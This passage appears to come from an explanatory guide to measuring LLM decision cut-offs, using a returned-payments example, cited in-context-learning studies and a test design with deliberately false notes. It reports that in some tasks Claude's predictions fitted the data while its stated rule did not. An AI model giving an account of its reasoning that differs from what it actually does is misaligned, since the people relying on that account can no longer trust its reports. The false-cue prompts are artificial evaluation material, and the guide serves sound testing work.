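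σ may be large because the model miscounts, answers the same prompt differently each time, or varies its cut-off. If it used 2.5% for half the account holders and 4.5% for the rest, the combined curve would be shallow even though the model applied each cut-off consistently. Fitting a separate curve for each group would show two sharp cut-offs. In the colour study, where models stated their own thresholds, fitting separate curves for apples and plain shapes would show whether the models applied different cut-offs to them.

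The formula also assumes that more of *s* always makes yes more likely. Fitting software will return a θ even if the model flags accounts at 3.5% and 5% but not at 4%, so the raw rates need checking first. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, 2024) found irregularities of this kind. Models were given 128 labelled points that a straight line could divide into two classes, then asked for the class of each point on a 50-by-50 grid. Conventional methods divided the grid cleanly, but the language models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, produced ragged regions with patches of one class inside the other.

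More examples raised accuracy without making the regions smooth, so a model could score well on a test set and still, in some places, reverse its answer after a tiny change in the input. The regions also changed when the researchers shuffled the examples, renamed the classes or stored the model's weights less precisely. A single θ would describe such a model poorly.

Garnelo and Czarnecki found that a newer model gave more orderly answers. On 20 tasks with two columns of numbers, Claude Opus 4.6's answers matched those of a conventional distance-based method in 91.6% of grid cells. They matched the class of the nearest example in 91.0%. In two dimensions, the model behaves much as if it labels a point by its neighbours. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over repeated answers, which removes some of the irregularity of a single run.

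The order disappeared in wider tables. The best match among 252 versions of conventional methods agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. Claude was also the only method whose accuracy fell as columns were added, even when the researchers spread two-dimensional data over up to 64 columns without adding information. A cut-off measured by varying one number in a simple prompt may therefore not hold for a customer file with dozens of fields.

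Asking the model for its rule cannot replace the sweep. In 14 of the 20 two-column tasks, the rule Claude stated did not fit the data. In 10 of these, its predictions were wrong too, so the rule may have been an accurate account of a bad method. In the other 4, its predictions largely fitted the data, so Claude must have been using something other than the rule it gave.

### A complete test for the payment example

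The following design combines these tests, using 200 accounts with 200 payments each. Each account has 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 11 returned payments, with 25 accounts at each number, so the bank should flag half of the accounts. The records mark payments "P" or "R" to keep all the prompts the same length. A random draw decides the amounts, the account holder's name and which payments are returned.

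Some prompts add a note with a false return rate. For an account with *k* returned payments, the note gives the rate for 13 − *k*, so an account with 7 gets the rate for 6. Every false rate points to the wrong decision, but the false rates as a group are identical to the true ones, so a model can't detect a false rate without checking the records.

Each prompt states that the records are authoritative and that any note may contain errors. A model that can count then has little reason to rely on the note. The warning may also make the model check more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so a second version without the warning is worth running.

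The table gives the expected accuracy of two imaginary models. The calculator always counts when it has records, and miscounting makes 5% of its decisions wrong. The cue follower uses whatever the note contains, and without a note it relies on a rough impression that is right 70% of the time.

| What the prompt contains | Calculator | Cue follower |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 95% | 70% |
| Records and true rate | 95% | 100% |
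| Records and false rate | 95% | 0% |
| True rate only | 100% | 100% |
| Records and false verdict word | 95% | 0% |
| Records, true rate and false verdict word | 95% | 100% if it uses the number, 0% if it uses the word |

When the prompt gives the true rate, the cue follower scores higher than the calculator, so an evaluation that used only those prompts would rank the two models in the wrong order. Besides these 1,200 calls, the design has 200 that ask only for the number of returned payments and 200 that repeat the first condition. The repeats show how often the model changes its answer by chance, which would otherwise look like an effect of the note.

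Real models will fall somewhere between the two columns, so the number of accounts matters. Suppose a model gives the answer implied by the false rate in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. The *Wilson interval*, a standard range for the true share *p* after observing a share p̂ in *n* cases, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If a model follows the note in 14 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so the model might follow the note about half the time or much more often. For 140 of 200 cases, the interval is 63% to 76%. This narrower interval requires 200 different accounts, since asking about the same account ten times doesn't provide ten independent cases.

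The number of returned payments also helps identify a third kind of model, which counts but relies on the note when its count is uncertain. This model should follow the false rate mainly at 6 and 7 returned payments, where a miscount by one can reverse the decision, and rarely at 2 and 11. A cue follower should follow it equally often at all four numbers. If a model followed the note for 45 of 50 accounts near the limit and 5 of 50 far from it, the ranges would be 79% to 96% and 4% to 21%, far enough apart to distinguish it from a cue follower.

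The same answers can be plotted against the true return rate. If the model is calculating, the curve rises between 3% and 3.5% whether the note is true, false or missing. The curve falls with false notes if the model is following the cue, because it flags the accounts with 2 returned payments and clears those with 11.
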